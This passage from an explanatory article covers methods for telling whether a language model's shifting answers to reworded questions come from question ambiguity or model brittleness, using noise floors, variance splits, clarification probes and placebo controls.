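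Mechanical changes, such as swapping in a synonym from a dictionary, avoid this problem but can distort a question in other ways. Chen and colleagues checked only that the new text was numerically similar to the old, which could miss a change in how the question is understood. It is safer to have people write the wordings, or at least check them.

### Repeating the same wording

The tester then puts each wording to the model many times, in a fresh conversation each time, to measure the noise floor (how much answers vary when nothing changes). In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed thousands of meaningless made-up words before exam questions and measured how often models still answered correctly. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by only 0.3 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of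 4.6 points, counting rises and falls alike. Random groups of runs that all lacked the made-up words also differed by an average of 2.2 points, so almost half of the apparent change was noise.

A measure that ignores the direction of a change always has a noise floor above zero, because chance rises and falls don't cancel out. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed.

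The noise floor also depends on the model and on what the tester measures. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that changing a questionnaire's language had an effect about five times the noise floor, but both figures compare averages over 30 simulated employees, so single answers would vary more. The language effect ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1. GPT-5.4 mini was one of the less repeatable models, so its noise floor may be well above the overall 0.05 points, and its language effect could be largely noise.

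Disagreement between repeats is not always a fault. If a question asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model can alternate between two correct answers.

Perfect agreement between repeated answers can also mislead. Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly they choose words. At a temperature of zero, a model that slightly favours "no" will say "no" almost every time, and a wording that makes "yes" slightly more likely can switch the answer to "yes" almost every time. The wording then seems to have reversed a firm view, although the model was nearly undecided. Repeating the question at a normal temperature would show the indecision.

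### Many questions and several wordings

With results for many questions, a tester can work out how much of the variation comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues did this for eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They added typos, stray punctuation, extra text and paraphrases to standard tests, and split the variance in correctness into two parts:

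Total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of the same question

The second part was more than 25 percent of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the models that anyone can download. But the researchers ran each version only once, so this part includes noise as well as any effect of the changes, and they describe it as an upper bound on that effect.

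The noise could be substantial. Imagine a model that answers half of the questions correctly 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, however they are worded. The total variance is 0.25, and 0.09 of it lies within questions. A single run of each version would attribute 36 percent of the variance to wording, although wording has no effect. The problem is probably smaller for Claude, which the researchers ran at a temperature of zero. Repeating each version would separate the noise:

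Total variance = between questions + between wordings of a question + between runs of a wording

The published shares also provide little information about rewording in particular. Typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points at worst, while paraphrases lowered it by about a point or less for most models. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points on paraphrases.

The tester should compare answers question by question, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models equivalent paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but the rate at which models switched between right and wrong answers reached more than 23 percent.

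Using several wordings of each question guards against one odd phrasing, and using many questions shows whether a result extends beyond a single topic. The pairs should include controls known to produce a change and controls known to produce none, to check that the procedure works.

### Unstable answers are a poor sign of ambiguity

Ambiguous questions do not reliably produce unstable answers, so the tester cannot stop here. The methods Chen and colleagues developed scored only 0.61 to 0.64 on average across four sets of questions. Their best result was on questions about pictures, where one method flagged 70 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones. At those rates, if one question in ten were ambiguous, fewer than a quarter of the flagged questions would be ambiguous. Many of the false alarms were clear but difficult questions that asked the model to count things.

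Zhang and colleagues looked for the same connection in exam questions. Three judge models flagged questions as ambiguous or missing information, and the number of flags was practically uncorrelated with how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed when the made-up words were added. The questions on which accuracy changed also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models was 0.00, although each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between random halves of its runs. If flaws in the questions had caused the changes, several models' accuracy should have changed on the same questions.

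This is good evidence that the instability came mostly from the models, but weaker evidence about ambiguity in general. The judges often disagreed, and 60 percent of the flagged questions were flagged by only one judge. The researchers also added irrelevant text instead of rewording the questions, and irrelevant text may do little to favour one reading over another.

The opposite error is just as likely, because a model can answer an ambiguous question very consistently. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from each of 539 clear questions, for example by replacing the names of three football tournaments with "those tournaments". Five models asked for clarification or pointed out the problem in at most 3.5 percent of cases. They often settled on one interpretation, and standard uncertainty measures rated these answers as more certain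 than wrong answers to clear questions.

The low rate of clarification is partly due to the instructions, which told the models to reply in one sentence and give only the answer. The models were also fairly old, and none reasoned step by step before answering. Even so, the study shows that 95 percent agreement between repeats doesn't prove that a question is clear.

### Asking how the model read the question

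When a model's answers change with the wording, the tester should first check whether its judgment has changed too. Whoever scores the replies should read each one in full, without knowing which wording produced it. If the "yes" or "no" answers conflict but the stated judgments agree, the likely cause is an answering habit. The tester can also check for this by replacing "yes" and "no" with full statements of each position.

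Next, the tester asks the model how it interpreted the question, as survey interviewers do with probes. Models rarely state their interpretation unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but typically gave a direct answer more than 95 percent of the time when asked the questions themselves.

The tester should ask an open question, such as what would happen to the marchers if the city did not allow the march, because asking whether a test question is ambiguous invites the model to find a problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, at least one judge flagged 42 percent of the exam questions, even though the instructions said to flag only clear problems.

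The tester should ask how the model read the question only after it has answered, so that the follow-up cannot influence the answer. The model may still make up its explanation afterwards, so the tester should treat the stated reading as a guess to check. If different stated readings go with different answers across runs, the question is more likely to be ambiguous. Supplying the readings directly is a stronger test, because the tester then controls which one the model uses.

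### Supplying the intended reading

The tester adds a sentence that settles the meaning and asks both wordings again, and should do this for each reasonable reading. For the march, the tester could state in one version that the city will leave the marchers alone unless it forbids the march, and in another that the march needs an official permit.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a good clarification of a factual question. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. The clarified question must have exactly one answer, and that answer must be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications count as equivalent if they lead to the same answer.

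For opinion questions, the first condition should require the clarified question to have one reading rather than one answer, because people can disagree about a march even when they know exactly what the city would do. Two clarifications can also get the same answer without being equivalent, since a model can oppose both a permit and a policy of leaving the marchers alone, for different reasons.

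To check their clarifications, Tang and colleagues have the model list possible answers, write a clarified question for each one, and answer each clarified question several times. They count an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. This removed many wrong answers, but a model that is confident in a false answer will also return to it. Testers of opinion questions should be especially careful with clarifications written by the model being tested, because the wording may favor the answer it has already given.

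Even a neutral definition can change an answer just by adding text. Zhang and colleagues found changes beyond the noise floor after adding ten tokens (short pieces of text) of made-up words. The tester therefore needs a placebo, a sentence of similar length that leaves the meaning open, such as one about the date of the march. If the placebo brings the answers to the two wordings as close together as the definition does, the definition has not shown that the question was ambiguous.

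### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 200 questions about what a city should permit, each in an "allow" and a "forbid" version, and puts each version to a model 20 times. The figures are invented. After the tester recodes the answers so that "should allow" and "should not forbid" count as the same view, two runs of the same question agree 95 percent of the time when the wording is the same and 78 percent when it differs.

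To interpret the 17-point difference, let p and q be the shares of runs in favour of permitting the activity under the two wordings of a question. Then

Agreement between repeats = 1 − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

Agreement across wordings = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Difference = (p − q)²

The first line is the average difference between the two wordings. The difference is 1 if a question's answers flip completely and 0 if they don't change at all. The average would therefore be 0.17 if 17 of every 100 questions flipped completely and the others stayed the same. With 200 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 22 flips per 100. With 20 questions, it would run from almost none to about 33, however many times the tester repeated each question.

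The tester now supplies a reading and asks again. Repeats still agree 95 percent of the time, and there are two possible results:

- *Agreement across wordings rises to 94 percent.* Only about 1 question in 100 still flips, which points to ambiguity.
- *Agreement across wordings is 79 percent.* About 16 questions in 100 still flip, so the tested readings explain almost none of the gap. If the stated judgments flip as well as the answer words, the model is brittle.

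The first result needs one more check, because ambiguity can cause a flip only if the question's readings lead the model to different answers. If the model's answers under the two supplied readings differ for 25 questions in 100, ambiguity can account for 17 flips. If they differ for only 3, ambiguity can't explain the flips, and the added sentence must have made the answers more consistent in some other way.

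The second result is only as reliable as the list of readings. If the tester has misunderstood what is unclear about the questions, the definition will clarify the wrong point, and the tester will mistake an ambiguous question for a brittle model. Asking people and other models for possible readings makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Ambiguous and brittle at once

A result between these two, such as 86 percent agreement, may mean that some questions are ambiguous and the model is brittle on others. Both faults can also affect the same question. Following Hiremath and Hiremath, we can treat a model's answers as a mixture over readings. With two readings,

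Share in favour = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is the share of runs that use the first reading, and a and b are the shares in favour under each reading. Ambiguity lets a change of wording affect w, while brittleness changes a or b. Here is an invented case:

| Wording | Runs using first reading | In favour, first reading | In favour, second reading | In favour overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow" | 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% |
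| "Forbid" (recoded) | 90% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

The overall gap is 47 points. If only the mix of readings had changed, the "forbid" figure would have been 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 percent, so 35 points of the gap would come from ambiguity and 12 from brittleness. If we instead change the answers first and the mix second, ambiguity accounts for 25 points and brittleness for 22. The gap can't be divided in a unique way because the two faults interact. Either way, clarifying the question would remove much of the gap but leave differences of 10 and 30 points within the two readings, so the tester should both rewrite the question and distrust the model's answers to it.

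The two faults can also cancel out. If the new wording favours a reading that makes the model more permissive, but also makes the model stricter under both readings, the overall answers may hardly change. Agreement between wordings therefore doesn't prove that the question is clear and the model reliable.

The mixture can also be used to check the clarifications. If the model's output gives the first reading in 40 percent of the unclarified runs, and its answers favour the march in 90 percent of runs clarified to the first reading and 20 percent of runs clarified to the second, then 48 percent of the unclarified answers should favour the march. If the real figure is 70 percent, either the reported readings are wrong or the clarifications biased the answers.

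### Where a model differs from a survey sample

The 21-point gap Rugg found described differences among many people, whereas the same gap in a model's answers to one question describes how one system varies from run to run. A thousand runs are more like interviewing one forgetful person a thousand times than interviewing a thousand people. They can give a very precise result for that model and question, but they provide no evidence about other models and little about other questions.

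A model asked to play many different people can still give less varied answers than a real population would. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the typical model's simulated employees gave answers only about half as spread out as real employees' answers on two of the questionnaires. A wording that sways only people with unusual opinions could therefore have no effect on the simulated sample.

Unlike a person, a model can answer both wordings without remembering the first, as long as the tester turns off any feature that carries information between conversations. Running the two wordings in random order over the same period also helps, because a company may update its model partway through a test.

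Famous survey questions are poorly suited to the main test, because a model trained on accounts of Rugg's result may reproduce it or avoid it. *Plausible but Not Valid* checked for memorised questions by asking 37 models to recall the wording of its questionnaires. No model reproduced more than 4.7 percent of the items almost word for word, and 22 models reproduced none. But the test used Lithuanian translations, and one model showed some knowledge of an English original. Rugg's question is short, in English and much discussed, so models are far more likely to have memorised it. Newly written questions avoid this problem, and comparing results on them with results on the famous ones would show how much memorisation affects the answers.

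Finally, a question can be ambiguous to people but not to a particular model. Tang and colleagues point out that a model with information about only the 2016 *Jungle Book* film can give only one answer about the snake. It may pass every step of this test, while someone who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name. The procedure can help explain why a model's answer changed, but finding out whether a question is clear to the people who will ask it still requires asking people.
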